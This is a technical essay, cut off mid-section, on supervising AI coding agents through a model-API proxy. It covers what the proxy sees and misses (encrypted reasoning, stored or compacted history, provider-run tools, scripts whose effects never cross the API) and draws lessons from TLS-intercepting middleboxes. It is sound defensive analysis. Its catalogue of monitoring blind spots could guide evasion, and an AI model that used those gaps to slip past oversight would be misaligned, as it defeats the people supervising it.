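# Monitoring and blocking AI agents at the model API: what a proxy can and cannot do

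## How an agent reaches its model, and where a proxy sits

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and carries out the actions specified in the model's replies. The model usually runs on remote servers belonging to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or to a cloud service. The model provider is whoever runs the model and answers the calls. The agent reaches the provider through an application programming interface (API), which defines the format of requests and replies. The harness is the software around the model that sends the requests, executes the actions and returns the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, both command-line coding agents, are harnesses.

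Organisations that let agents work on their code and data want to record what the agents do and be able to block some of it. They might do both at the connection between the harness and the provider, called the API boundary. A model-API proxy sits on this connection and receives each request before the provider does and each reply before the harness does. It can log a message, change it or refuse to pass it on. How well the proxy can enforce a rule on an agent depends on how the agent loop works.

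### The agent loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a small billing program. The harness runs on the developer's laptop and offers the model one tool, a shell that runs commands. In answer to the first request the model asked for a run of the test suite, and the harness ran it. The second request then looks roughly like this:

```
{
  "instructions": "Work in the repository /work/billing. ...",
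  "tools": [
    { "name": "shell",
      "description": "Runs a shell command and returns its output",
      "parameters": { "command": "text", "workdir": "text" } }
  ],
  "input": [
    { "type": "message",
      "text": "Fix the failing test test_invoice_total." },
    { "type": "function_call", "call_id": "c1", "name": "shell",
      "arguments": { "command": "pytest", "workdir": "/work/billing" } },
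    { "type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "c1",
      "output": "1 failed, 41 passed. Expected 108.00, got 100.00" }
  ]
}
```

The field names follow OpenAI's format, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, walks through for Codex. `instructions` holds the standing orders that come with the harness, `tools` describes what the model may ask for, and `input` carries the task and everything that has happened since. The reply contains a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something:

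```
{
  "output": [
    { "type": "function_call", "call_id": "c2", "name": "shell",
      "arguments": { "command": "cat src/invoice.py",
                     "workdir": "/work/billing" } }
  ]
}
```

Nothing has happened on the laptop yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness takes the name and arguments from the reply, runs the command with whatever permissions it has on that machine, and appends the text of the file to the history under the same identifier, `c2`. Then it sends a third request. Anthropic's format has the same parts under other names. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows a `tool_use` block in the reply and a `tool_result` block with the same identifier in the next request.

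The rest of the job follows the same pattern. The model's next four replies contain tool calls to edit the file, run the tests again, commit the change (record it in the project's history) and push it (upload it to the server where the team keeps its code). After these six tool calls, the reply to the seventh request contains only a message for the developer, and the loop ends because there is no tool call to run.

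As Bolin describes it, Codex sends the full conversation with each request and does not rely on the provider to store it, so the total amount of data sent grows with the square of the number of calls. A proxy that received only the seventh request could therefore still read the six earlier tool calls and their results, unless the conversation had grown long enough for Codex to replace the history with something shorter.

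Some tools are exceptions because the provider runs them itself. Anthropic does this for web search, fetching web pages, running code in its own sandbox and searching for tools. A single request can set off several searches on Anthropic's servers, and the work has usually finished by the time the reply reaches the customer.

### Where a control can sit

When an agent pushes to the code server, the model first generates the command on the provider's machines. The reply carries the command across the API boundary to the harness, which reads it and starts a process. The operating system then lets that process open a network connection. Someone can place a control at any of these stages.

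| Position | Who usually runs it | What passes there |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company or cloud service that runs the model | All requests and replies, and the tools that run on its own servers |
| Model-API proxy | The organisation's platform or security team, or an outside router service | Requests and replies: task, history, tool calls, results |
| Harness | A vendor or open-source project writes it; the developer and the organisation configure it | Tool calls at the moment of execution |
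| Tool gateway | The platform team, or the team that owns the tools | Calls from the harness to separate tool servers |
| Operating system and network | Whoever administers the machine and its network | Processes, files and connections, whether or not a tool call led to them |

The tool gateway is the position most easily confused with the model-API proxy. Many harnesses reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for talking to tool servers, and a tool gateway sits between the harness and those servers. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one that keeps credentials out of the agents' configuration and checks every MCP tool call against a profile. It would have nothing to check in the billing example, because the shell tool runs inside the harness without a tool server. People confuse the two positions partly because one product often fills both.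 *agentgateway* (Baeke, 2026), a practitioner's account of an open-source gateway of that name, describes separate "lanes" for model calls, MCP tool calls and traffic between agents, each with its own rules.

A harness usually controls an agent's actions by checking permission before executing them. In manual mode, Claude Code usually needs the user's approval to change a file, execute a shell command or make a network request. In auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a second model reviews the actions instead, and recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in this mode. Such controls may cover only part of what a harness can do. Codex's sandbox restricts file and network access for its own shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers must supply their own guardrails.

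Researchers who map these positions disagree on where the model-API proxy belongs. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, lists a wrapper around each tool in the agent's own code, a gateway in front of an MCP server, a web proxy on the agent's network path, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. None of the four is specific to the connection with the model. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, sort deployed systems into eight designs, from no control at all to enforcement in the operating system's kernel. They put "model-only proxies" in the class with no enforcement, alongside harnesses that check nothing. They based this on documentation and did not run such a proxy, but the placement follows from their definition, which counts an action as checked only if the channel it travels on passes through the control. A push, for example, travels from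 the laptop to the code server, and only the text that led to it crosses the API boundary.

*Steerability via constraints* (2026) proposes supervising coding agents by running them in a virtual machine, restricting their network access to a short list of trusted domains, and intercepting every model call with an inference proxy. The proxy checks prompts and responses for instructions that an attacker has planted in text the agent reads, and more specialised checks are planned. The proposal relies on the virtual machine and the network filter as well as the proxy.

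### Why organisations install proxies

Most organisations that run a model-API proxy do so for ordinary administrative reasons. Anthropic's *LLM gateway* lists credentials, usage tracking, cost controls, audit logging and the ability to switch providers. Credentials may be the most pressing. Baeke points out that without a proxy, each agent needs the provider's API key, and nobody has a single place to see which models the agents use or what the calls cost. With a proxy, each developer holds a credential that works only at the proxy, and the proxy holds the single credential for the provider account. Anthropic describes this arrangement for its own gateway and for others. When a developer leaves, the organisation only has to revoke that developer's credential. A proxy that counts tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) can also cap what an agent spends per minute.

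The same proxy can also enforce policy. In agentgateway's *Claude Code CLI proxy*, a tutorial from the project that Baeke tried, the sample rule rejects any prompt containing the phrase "credit card" before it reaches Anthropic. The tutorial's stated aim is broader: to pass every request, including prompts, tool calls and file reads, through the gateway, where the organisation can inspect and log it. An organisation that already uses a proxy to manage its bills can therefore start supervising agents there with little extra work, though a tool built to count tokens may or may not supervise them well.

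All of this requires the proxy to get past encryption. Harness and provider normally communicate over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "https" in web addresses. TLS encrypts everything between two endpoints, and the client checks a certificate to make sure it has reached the right one. A device that merely forwards the connection can see little beyond the addresses, the timing and the amount of data. A model-API proxy gets the content through TLS termination, which means it acts as the far endpoint of the harness's connection, decrypts what arrives, and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the full request and response therefore exist as plaintext inside the proxy. This works because someone has deliberately pointed the harness at the proxy. Codex has a configurable endpoint, and Claude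 Code takes the proxy's address from one environment variable. In agentgateway's tutorial, the connection from the harness to the proxy does not use TLS, because the proxy's address is on the developer's own machine. The provider receives what looks like an ordinary request, and the harness cannot determine from the reply whether the proxy passed on the provider's exact words.

### Three rules, and the case for the API boundary

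The organisation in the example gives its coding agent three rules.

1. **Never push to the main branch.** The main branch is the shared version of the program that the rest of the team builds on. The agent may push its fix to a branch of its own, for a person to review.
2. **Run the tests before committing.** The same two commands in the opposite order break the rule.
3. **Data read from the secrets file must not reach the network.** The repository contains a file with the password of the billing database, which the tests need in order to run.

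They are close to what real products enforce. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed*, the reviewing model in Claude Code by default blocks force pushes (pushes that overwrite history on the server) and attempts to send sensitive data to external endpoints.

Read literally, the secrets rule can be broken by an agent just opening the secrets file with a tool call, because the harness then sends the contents over the network to the model provider in the next request. If the tests load the password themselves and never print it, the provider doesn't receive it. An organisation that already trusts its provider with its source code may choose to exempt that connection and apply the rule to every other destination.

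The attraction of enforcing such rules at the API boundary is easy to see. The model affects the laptop only through its replies, so a control on the replies gets each decision before its effect. The requests supply context that a bare record of system events lacks, such as the task, the earlier commands and their output. A change of address is enough to bring a harness under the proxy, so one installation can serve many agents whose code the organisation did not write. And the proxy can run on a separate machine, out of reach of a process on the laptop. Spelled out, though, the claim that a proxy there can make the agent keep the three rules rests on five premises:

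1. **The proxy can read the traffic.** It must obtain the requests and replies in plain form and parse them, and nothing that bears on the rules may stay hidden inside them.
2. **The traffic settles whether a rule is broken.** A perfect reader with unlimited time, given only the requests and replies, could tell whether a push goes to the main branch, whether the tests ran before the commit, and whether data from the secrets file is on its way out.
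3. **The proxy judges correctly and in time.** A real proxy has to reach the perfect reader's verdict with the software it has, and reach it before the harness acts. Replies arrive as a stream of small pieces, so the proxy has to decide while the message is still coming in or else hold it back.
4. **Every model call crosses the proxy, and stopping a message stops the act.** The agent must have no second way to reach a model, and no way to push, commit or send data that a withheld reply would leave open.
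5. **The proxy can be trusted.** Whoever controls it holds the prompts, the code and the credentials in plain text, and could rewrite a tool call as easily as block one.

The second and third premises are easy to confuse. A better classifier in the proxy might help if only the third fails for a rule, but not if the second fails, because then the messages don't contain the evidence.

Whether a model-API proxy enforces anything depends on the fourth premise. Toyoda and colleagues are right that the push itself never passes through the proxy, so a defender has to argue that the push cannot happen without a model reply that did pass through it. Shaw refers to complete mediation, an old requirement in computer security that every access be checked. The fourth premise amounts to a claim that the API boundary meets this requirement indirectly.

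A proxy that only keeps a log for later review has to do less. It can judge the traffic slowly or leave that to people, and it doesn't need to be able to stop anything. It still has to receive all the traffic and be able to read it, and the reviewers have to trust the log.

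## What the proxy can read

If the proxy can decrypt the connection, it has every request and reply as plain text. The harness can only run a tool call that it can parse, and the proxy receives the same bytes, so it can read every command in the billing example. Most of what the proxy can't read is data that the harness passes back to the provider without needing to understand it. Some work never appears in the messages because the provider does it on its own machines.

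### What a request and a reply contain

Besides the instructions, tools, task and history in the billing example, a request includes the model's name and a credential, which the proxy can use to identify whose agent is calling. A reply also includes the number of tokens used and the reason the model stopped. The proxy can use the identifiers on tool calls to pair each call with its result across messages.

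When the billing agent asks to push, the API request that produced that reply contains the developer's instruction to fix the test, the output showing 100.00 where the test expected 108.00, the edit, the second test run and the commit. A reviewer can see from this what the push was for. A network log of the same job would show only some connections to the provider, one connection to the code server, and the time and size of each.

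Each request repeats the history because the model needs it for its next step. Anthropic's *Advanced tool use* treats this as a drawback, since intermediate results "pile up in context whether they're useful or not". The repetition helps a reviewer, though, because a proxy that restarts halfway through a job can catch up. The proxy can also compare the history in a new request with its own earlier log and notice if the harness has altered an old result.

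Real gateways often extract much less. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes PayPal's gateway, which serves more than 12,000 developers and handles roughly 200 billion tokens a day. The gateway reads each request to find the model, check the caller and apply budgets. A filter translates the reply between vendors' formats, counts tokens and records which tools the model called. Another service computes metrics from copies of the messages without storing their content. Checks for sensitive data run only where a use case requires them, and a separate platform controls which tools agents may access. Such records might show that the billing agent called `shell` six times, but not which commands it ran.

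A proxy also has to be able to parse the format of what it receives. agentgateway's tutorial configures the gateway to parse only the path for Anthropic's messages and to forward requests on every other path without treating them as model traffic. PayPal's filter counts the fields it cannot classify. Providers add new kinds of content often enough that a parser can become outdated, and a proxy that forwards whatever it doesn't recognise will then miss content that an updated parser could have read.

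The remaining gaps come from how the providers designed their APIs, and a better parser would not close them.

| Feature | What the customer's proxy receives | What only the provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A token count, often an encrypted copy, and a summary if the request asks for one | The reasoning itself |
| Stored conversation | The new input and an identifier for the rest | Earlier turns that did not cross this proxy |
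| Compacted history | An encrypted item in place of older turns | The contents of that item |
| Provider-run web search | Usually the query, page addresses, titles and cited passages | The full text that the model received |
| Model-written program run by the provider | The code, its calls to the customer's tools, their results and the final output | The running program and its intermediate values |
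| Provider-run harness | The task, the settings and whatever the provider sends back | The loop between harness and model |

### Reasoning

Current models usually work through a problem in text before they answer or call a tool. This text would be the most direct evidence of why an agent did something, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic returns it in readable form.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a reply carries the reasoning in separate blocks, and the readable text in such a block is at most a summary, which a different model writes. On newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the default is no text at all. A reply from the billing agent might then contain this:

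```
{ "type": "thinking", "thinking": "", "signature": "Rk9x..." },
{ "type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_07", "name": "shell",
  "input": { "command": "git push origin fix-invoice-total" } }
```

The `signature` holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. The harness sends it back unchanged with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so the model can continue its earlier reasoning. On these two models, the customer cannot turn the reasoning off.

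Similarly, OpenAI's API returns no raw reasoning, and it includes a summary only if the client requests one. When OpenAI is not storing the conversation, the reply includes the reasoning as encrypted content for the harness to send back later. A proxy can still see how many reasoning tokens the model used, for example 20,000 before a one-line command.

Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) contrasts this with ChatGPT, where the server keeps the raw reasoning and the user sees summaries. An API customer receives the raw reasoning in encrypted form. A proxy's log may therefore hold an agent's complete reasoning for months in a form that no one at the organisation can decrypt.

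The organisation can recover part of what is missing. The harness can ask for summaries through a setting in the request, and a proxy that rewrites requests could presumably do the same. Several recent Claude models also write progress updates, short notes before a tool call on what the model has found and what it will do next. Anthropic has a display mode in beta that returns these updates while keeping the reasoning hidden. They are close to what a reviewer wants, which is a plain statement of purpose right before each command, but the model can skip any of them and writes fewer in long chains of tool calls. Prompting the model to put its reasoning into the answer is a poor substitute, because several Claude models may refuse to do this.

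An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself has more choice. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises anyone serving its open models in one common format to return the raw reasoning unless the request excludes it. A proxy in front of a server that does this could log all the reasoning returned.

The proxy doesn't need the agent's reasoning to check the billing agent's three rules, because none of them depends on it and the commands for the push, the test run and the commit are all readable. Hidden reasoning is more of a problem when a reviewer wants to know why the agent ran a command. An agent might use the same command to open the secrets file because the tests could not connect to the database or because it was looking for a password to use elsewhere. A summary may help the reviewer tell these apart, but it is another model's account of the reasoning.

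Encrypted reasoning also limits what a proxy can edit. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI drops a piece of reasoning if an earlier tool result has changed. On its newest models, Anthropic may reject the whole request in that case. So a proxy that removes a password from a tool result has to make the identical replacement in every later request that repeats the result.

### Conversations stored or compacted by the provider

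The advantage of repeated context depends on the harness actually repeating it. Codex does, but OpenAI's API has a shorter way. OpenAI lets a request name the previous response, or a stored conversation, and send only what is new. The billing agent's last request would shrink to something like this:

```
{
  "previous_response_id": "resp_6",
  "input": [
    { "type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "c6",
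      "output": "fix-invoice-total -> fix-invoice-total" }
  ]
}
```

If the proxy logged the first six exchanges, it can follow the identifiers back and rebuild the job. Otherwise it has only a single line of output and no record of the task. This can happen without anyone trying to avoid the proxy, since OpenAI's stored conversations can continue across sessions, devices and jobs, and the earlier part may have come from a machine that connects directly. The one clue in the reply is the input count. OpenAI still bills the earlier turns as input, so a very large count for a very short request means the model has processed a lot of text that the proxy hasn't.

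The organisation can close most of this gap. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, and that limit doesn't apply to items in a stored conversation. The customer can retrieve stored responses through the API, so a proxy could fetch the missing turns before checking the new one, though this would add some delay. It could also reject any request that continues a conversation it has not monitored from the start.

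Compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with something shorter, is harder to undo. OpenAI's replacement is an encrypted item "not intended to be human-interpretable". Vercel, a cloud company that runs a model gateway, says that Codex calls OpenAI's compaction service automatically when a developer points Codex at the gateway. Codex then sends the encrypted item in place of the original history. OpenAI can also compact a conversation on its own servers during an ordinary call, once the token count crosses a threshold.

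A proxy that has handled every call in a job has already seen the messages that the encrypted item replaced. If it saved them, the only thing it can't determine is how much of them is still available to the model. If it relied on each request to supply the history, it loses the early part of the longest jobs, where a reviewer is least able to guess what happened. Any proxy meant for oversight therefore needs to keep its own log from the first call onward.

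### Tools and programs that run at the provider

When Anthropic runs a tool itself, the call and its result normally reach a customer's proxy in the same reply. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes an exception. If the model calls one of these tools and one of the customer's tools together, Anthropic returns both calls first and runs its own tool only after the harness sends the result of the customer's tool. The proxy can then read the call to Anthropic's tool before that tool runs.

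A proxy can read only part of the search results. In Anthropic's *Web search tool*, each result has a readable address and title, but the page's content is encrypted. The final answer may quote short passages. *Steerability via constraints* proposes that a proxy check the text an agent reads for instructions planted by an attacker. If the text comes from a search that Anthropic ran, the proxy can identify the page but cannot scan its content. It could download the page itself, though a website may serve different text to different visitors.

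Newer versions of the search tool can hide more from a proxy. By default, the model writes code that runs the searches and filters the results before the model reads them. A setting in the request can make Anthropic leave these searches and their results out of the reply. A proxy can see this setting and refuse the request.

Model-written code hides less from the proxy than it might seem to, because its calls to the customer's tools still pass through the API. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking 20 employees against their expense limits. With ordinary tool calls, the model would request each employee's records in turn and read thousands of entries. With this feature, it writes one program, which runs in a container on Anthropic's servers. When the program needs one of the customer's tools, it pauses, and the API returns a tool call marked with the program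 that made it. The harness looks up the records and sends them back, and the program continues. The model receives only the final list of people over their limits.

The proxy receives the program, all 20 lookups, all 20 sets of records and the final list, so it receives more of the data than the model does. It has no record of what the program does between pauses. The model also doesn't decide on each lookup separately, so a reviewer has to work out the purpose of each one from the code.

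OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar feature in which the program, its calls to the customer's functions and its output appear as separate readable items. OpenAI's programs start fresh each time and have no direct network access, so they can affect outside systems only through tools that the request enables. OpenAI nonetheless recommends ordinary direct calls for writes and for anything that needs approval. Anthropic's containers can last for 30 days, and a later request can reuse one by giving its identifier, so a short program may depend on a file from last week that does not appear in the current conversation.

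Visibility drops much further when the provider also runs the harness. In OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API*, the customer starts an agent with one call that specifies the task, model, tools and environment. OpenAI then runs the Codex harness and sends the tool calls to a sandbox. The connection between harness and model is inside OpenAI, where customers cannot place a proxy. If the sandbox is on the customer's machines, the customer can still record what runs there. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a related feature in which one request allows an agent to start a tree of subagents, so a proxy that counts requests would count the whole tree as one. OpenAI coordinates the subagents and sets no fixed limit on their number or the tree's depth.

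### Requested, executed and reported actions

Even when the harness runs on the developer's laptop and every message is readable, the proxy sees only the action the model requested and the result the harness reported. It doesn't see the action the harness executed, which is distinct from both. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides tool use into five steps, and execution by the application is the only one that doesn't cross the API boundary.

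They usually agree, but suppose the billing repository contains a script called `check.sh`, which runs the tests. Last week a colleague added a line that pushes the current version to the main branch whenever all the tests pass. The script prints only the test summary. The agent, which has never opened the file, asks to run it.

| | Content | Visible to the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | `./scripts/check.sh` | Yes, in the reply |
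| Executed | The tests, then a push to the main branch | No |
| Reported | `42 passed` | Yes, in the next request |

The agent has broken the first rule, but the word "push" appears nowhere in the traffic. Decrypting the reasoning wouldn't reveal the push, because the model had no information about it either.

If the agent had edited the script, the edit would have passed through the proxy as a tool call, perhaps in a different session weeks earlier. A proxy that kept records for long enough could connect that edit to the later command. If the agent had printed the file just before running it, the proxy would have the contents from that moment. But a colleague or another program on the laptop can also change files, and those changes may not appear in any API message. A command's effect depends on files that the command doesn't include, and even a routine command like `pytest` runs whatever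 code the test files contain.

The harness can also cause the difference. It may ask the developer for permission and be refused, or it may cut a long output short. The protocol doesn't verify that a reported result came from a real execution. For example, the sample program in Anthropic's guide to server tools handles a request to run `uname -a`, a command that identifies the operating system. To keep the example brief, the program returns a fixed line of text without running the command. The model receives a plausible description of a Linux machine, and a proxy would see the same text.

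A delay can also make the traffic differ from what happened. When a program in Anthropic's container calls a customer's tool and gets no answer within about four minutes, it receives a timeout error, and the model typically tries again. But the first call may still be running on the customer's side, or may have finished. The traffic then contains two requests and one reported failure, though the tool may have done its work twice. OpenAI advises developers to design tools so that a repeated call does no extra harm.

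### What the logs are good for

Even for an organisation that logs executions, the API log is still the best single record of what an agent was trying to do. An operating system log can show that a process running under the developer's account started `git`, but not whether the developer asked for that, which test had just failed, or what the model had just read. The API log has all of this, along with the exact text of each report that the harness sent. Even if a report was false, the log explains the model's next step, because the model acted on that report.

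The provider and the harness can also keep records of the conversation. The provider's is fuller, since it can include the raw reasoning, but the customer doesn't control it. OpenAI's *Your data* gives a default retention of up to 30 days for abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses. The harness's transcript can include permission decisions, but it usually sits on the machine where the agent runs commands. A proxy on a separate machine avoids this, and the organisation can choose how long to keep the proxy's log.

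The log is good evidence of what the developer asked for and which actions the model chose. It is weaker evidence of the model's intent in choosing them, because the reasoning is missing or summarised.

Reviewers can find out what was executed by joining the API log to other records. In the `check.sh` case, the laptop's operating system can record that the script started `git` and that `git` connected to the code server, and the code server can record that the main branch changed. Combined with the API log, these records show that the agent asked to run the tests and that the push came from inside the script. Without the API log, a reviewer might well conclude that the agent had ignored its instructions.

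## Encryption and the experience of network middleboxes

In the `check.sh` case, everything that crosses the proxy looks harmless while the laptop pushes to the main branch. Network engineers know this kind of problem well. For decades, organisations have used middleboxes, devices that inspect, filter or change traffic between two endpoints. A simple firewall decides by address and port whether a packet (a small unit of network data) may pass. Deep packet inspection also searches the contents of packets, for example for traces of a known virus. A TLS-intercepting proxy first decrypts web traffic so that it can search the contents. A model-API proxy does much the same job, and engineers were arguing about what such devices can achieve and what they break long before anyone ran an AI agent.

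### The end-to-end argument

The best-known argument against doing work in the middle of a network comes from Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984). *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* argues that some functions "can completely and correctly be implemented only with the knowledge and help" of the applications at the two ends of a communication system, so the system cannot provide them by itself. The paper allows one exception, which is that an incomplete version in the middle may still be worth having because it improves performance.

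Their main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network can check each packet and resend the damaged ones, but the file can also be corrupted on the first computer's disk, in memory, or while the second computer writes it. The receiving program therefore has to read the finished file back from its own disk, compute a checksum and send that checksum to the first computer for comparison. With this check in place, a more reliable network only reduces the number of retries.

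Programmers at MIT relied on a network that checked every packet on each hop between gateways. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes it passed. The swaps happened in the gateway's memory, between checks, so the checks missed them. Over time the fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare the files with old printouts by hand.

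Delivery receipts are closer to an agent's situation. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, confirmed every message that reached its destination computer, but these confirmations were of little use to applications. An application needed confirmation that the other computer had acted on the message, which only the application there could provide.

Saltzer and colleagues warn that the ends must be identified carefully. The ends of an API call are the harness and the model provider, while the ends of a push are the `git` program on the laptop and the code server. The proxy sits between the harness and the model provider, but the rule about the main branch concerns pushes. By the end-to-end argument, the complete check belongs on the code server, which can refuse a push to the main branch whatever led the laptop to send it. No receiving end can be relied on to enforce the secrets rule,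 because the data could go to any address and whoever runs the receiving computer may be the one who wants the password.

The exception for incomplete versions applies only partly to a proxy. A weak check in the network doesn't harm a file transfer, because the final checksum catches the errors it misses. Similarly, a proxy that stops most forbidden pushes is useful if the code server refuses the rest. Without that second check, every forbidden push the proxy misses reaches the main branch. Agents also adapt, unlike transmission errors, and will usually try another command when one fails.

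The end-to-end argument has a gap on security. In the file example, both ends want the file to arrive intact, but an organisation that supervises an agent doesn't fully trust one of the ends, so that end's "knowledge and help" are worth less. Saltzer and colleagues allow for this. They want applications to do their own encryption, but accept that a network might also encrypt everything automatically, as a further safeguard against a misbehaving program that deliberately sends information out. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, makes trust an explicit criterion for deciding where a function should go.

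*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) goes further and calls the network the natural place to enforce data minimisation (passing on only what a task needs) and control over where agents may send data. It criticises today's defences, such as prompt guardrails and output filters, for sitting almost entirely in applications and endpoints. This is a fair point about the secrets rule, because the agent runs commands on the laptop, which is the only end the organisation controls. The point is weaker for the push rule, because the organisation already has an end that the agent doesn't control.

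### How a middlebox obtains plaintext

A TLS client accepts a server only if the server presents a certificate for the right name, signed by a certificate authority the client trusts. To intercept web traffic, administrators add their own authority to the trusted list on every machine they manage. When a browser connects to a website, the middlebox answers in the site's place. It generates a certificate for the site's name and signs it with the organisation's authority, so the browser accepts it without a warning. The middlebox then decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic, as a model-API proxy does.

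Some sites tell browsers to accept only a particular key, a practice known as pinning. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) explains that pinning did not stop interception, because Chrome, Firefox and Safari skipped the check whenever the certificate came from an authority that an administrator had installed.

A model-API proxy usually needs none of this, because harnesses connect to it by its own name. But an installed certificate also lets an organisation read model traffic from a harness that nobody has configured to use the proxy, provided the traffic passes through the organisation's network and the harness trusts the certificate.

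In a third arrangement, the website gives the intermediary access. A content delivery network, which serves copies of a site from machines near its visitors, often holds the site's private key or obtains certificates in its name. The browser's encrypted connection then ends at the delivery network, and the browser can't detect this. This is one reason *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot, 2020) treats the meaning of an "end" as having shifted.

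Each of these arrangements can fail to deliver readable content:

| Situation | What the middlebox can see |
|---|---|
| The client accepts the middlebox's certificate | The full content of requests and replies |
| The client rejects it | The address, usually the server's name, and a failed connection |
| The application encrypts its content a second time | The outer message, with unreadable data inside it |
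| The client hides the server's name and the middlebox doesn't intercept | The address, the timing, the amount of data, and the name of a hosting company |

A program that uses its own list of trusted certificate authorities may reject the middlebox's certificate. It then closes the connection before sending a request, so the middlebox can record which server the program tried to reach but not what it would have sent. The administrator must either leave the program broken or exempt its connections from inspection. The same failure is easy to notice with a model-API proxy, because a harness that rejects the proxy's certificate gets no replies from the model.

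A second layer of encryption is harder to deal with, because the connection works normally. A common example is the encrypted reasoning that model providers return. An intermediary can block whatever it cannot read, but blocking this reasoning would remove data the model needs for its next step. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, concede that if an attacker controls a computer on each side, a device in between can do little about encrypted or otherwise hidden channels. An API proxy has an advantage in one respect, because the other end of its connection is normally a commercial provider with no interest in helping an agent get around its customer's rules. The organisation has no such assurance when the laptop connects to some other server.

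### Hidden server names

TLS has traditionally left the server's name readable. The client sends it in the ClientHello, the first message of a connection, and many filters use it to decide whether to allow the connection. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), a TLS extension, hides the name. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026) define it in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, which became a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force in March 2026.

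With ECH, the client sends an outer message that names only the hosting company's front server and contains an encrypted message naming the site the client wants. An observer learns which hosting company the client uses, but not which of its sites the client is visiting. The observer can still see the server's address, and can see the site's name if the client looks it up through unencrypted DNS, the internet's directory of names.

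ECH doesn't defeat an intercepting proxy on machines that the organisation manages. The proxy ignores the extension, which it doesn't support, and presents a certificate for the name in the outer message. If the client trusts the proxy's certificate authority for that name, it can treat this as a genuine signal that ECH is off and retry without it, which reveals the real name to the proxy. If the client doesn't trust the authority, the connection fails. Rescorla and colleagues also mention that companies can more simply switch ECH off by policy on their own machines.

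ECH is widely but unevenly deployed. In *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues (2026) scanned 13.4 million domains and found that 8.2% supported ECH in February 2025. Cloudflare, a large content delivery network, ran 99.99% of those. About one in five Firefox users made at least one ECH connection a day between April and September 2025. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, still lacked support in early 2026, so many servers had no easy way to offer ECH.

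None of this affects traffic to a model-API proxy, because the proxy is the endpoint and receives everything the harness sends it. But ECH can undermine the network filter that is supposed to stop the agent from reaching anything else. If the filter permits a hosting company's addresses and relies on the server's name to tell good sites from bad, it can't tell them apart under ECH. An organisation can avoid the problem with forced egress, where the network blocks all outgoing connections except those through an approved intermediary.

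### What interception did to security

An intercepting middlebox takes over from the browser in checking the server's certificate and choosing the encryption for the onward connection. Durumeric and colleagues measured how well such products did this. To detect interception, they used the characteristic set and order of encryption options that each browser offers in its ClientHello. A middlebox opens its own connection with its own software, so its ClientHello looks different, but the web request inside often still names the original browser. If a request names Chrome but arrives over a connection that Chrome could not have made, the server can tell that the connection was intercepted.

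They applied this to 7.75 billion connections in 2015 and 2016 at three places: the servers that deliver Firefox updates (where only certain Firefox versions should connect), a group of shopping sites, and Cloudflare. They also graded each intercepted connection against the one the browser would have made by itself. The last three columns are shares of the intercepted connections.

| Measured at | Intercepted | Less secure | More secure | Severely broken |
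|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 65.7% | 0.0% | 36.8% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 4.1% | 17.7% |
| Cloudflare, US networks | 10.9% | 45.3% | 14.0% | 16.0% |

"Severely broken" means that an attacker on the network could have decrypted the connection. The Cloudflare rate is the least certain because automated programs often pretend to be browsers. The researchers reduced it from a raw figure of 31% by excluding hosting companies and small networks, and then everything outside the United States. All three rates were still more than ten times the earlier estimates of 0.2% and 0.4%.

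Some of the interception came from antivirus programs on people's own computers, but corporate middleboxes did worse. Among the shopping-site connections whose headers showed signs of a middlebox, 62.3% were less secure and 58.1% were severely broken. In laboratory tests of twelve corporate products with default settings, eleven weakened the connection and five introduced severe flaws, including one that didn't check certificates at all. Users had no way to notice, because their browsers received only the middlebox's certificate.

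These numbers are about ten years old, and the weak encryption options behind many of the bad grades have since gone out of use. In *Monsters in the Middleboxes*, a later Cloudflare blog post, Fisher and Valenta describe interception as still common. They released a library for detecting it and a public dashboard of what Cloudflare observes.

A model-API proxy makes the same kind of second connection, and the harness cannot check it either. Securing that connection is easier for an API proxy, because it connects to a handful of providers that keep their encryption current, while a corporate middlebox had to handle every website its users might visit, including badly configured ones. An organisation can test in a few minutes whether its proxy rejects a false certificate for the provider's name. The study is a good reason to run that test, since several established manufacturers had evidently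 not done so.

### Why an intermediary and an endpoint read the same bytes differently

A monitor may misread traffic even when the traffic is unencrypted and the monitor receives all of it. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich studied this problem in intrusion detection systems, which watch a network link for signs of attack, and they give three causes.

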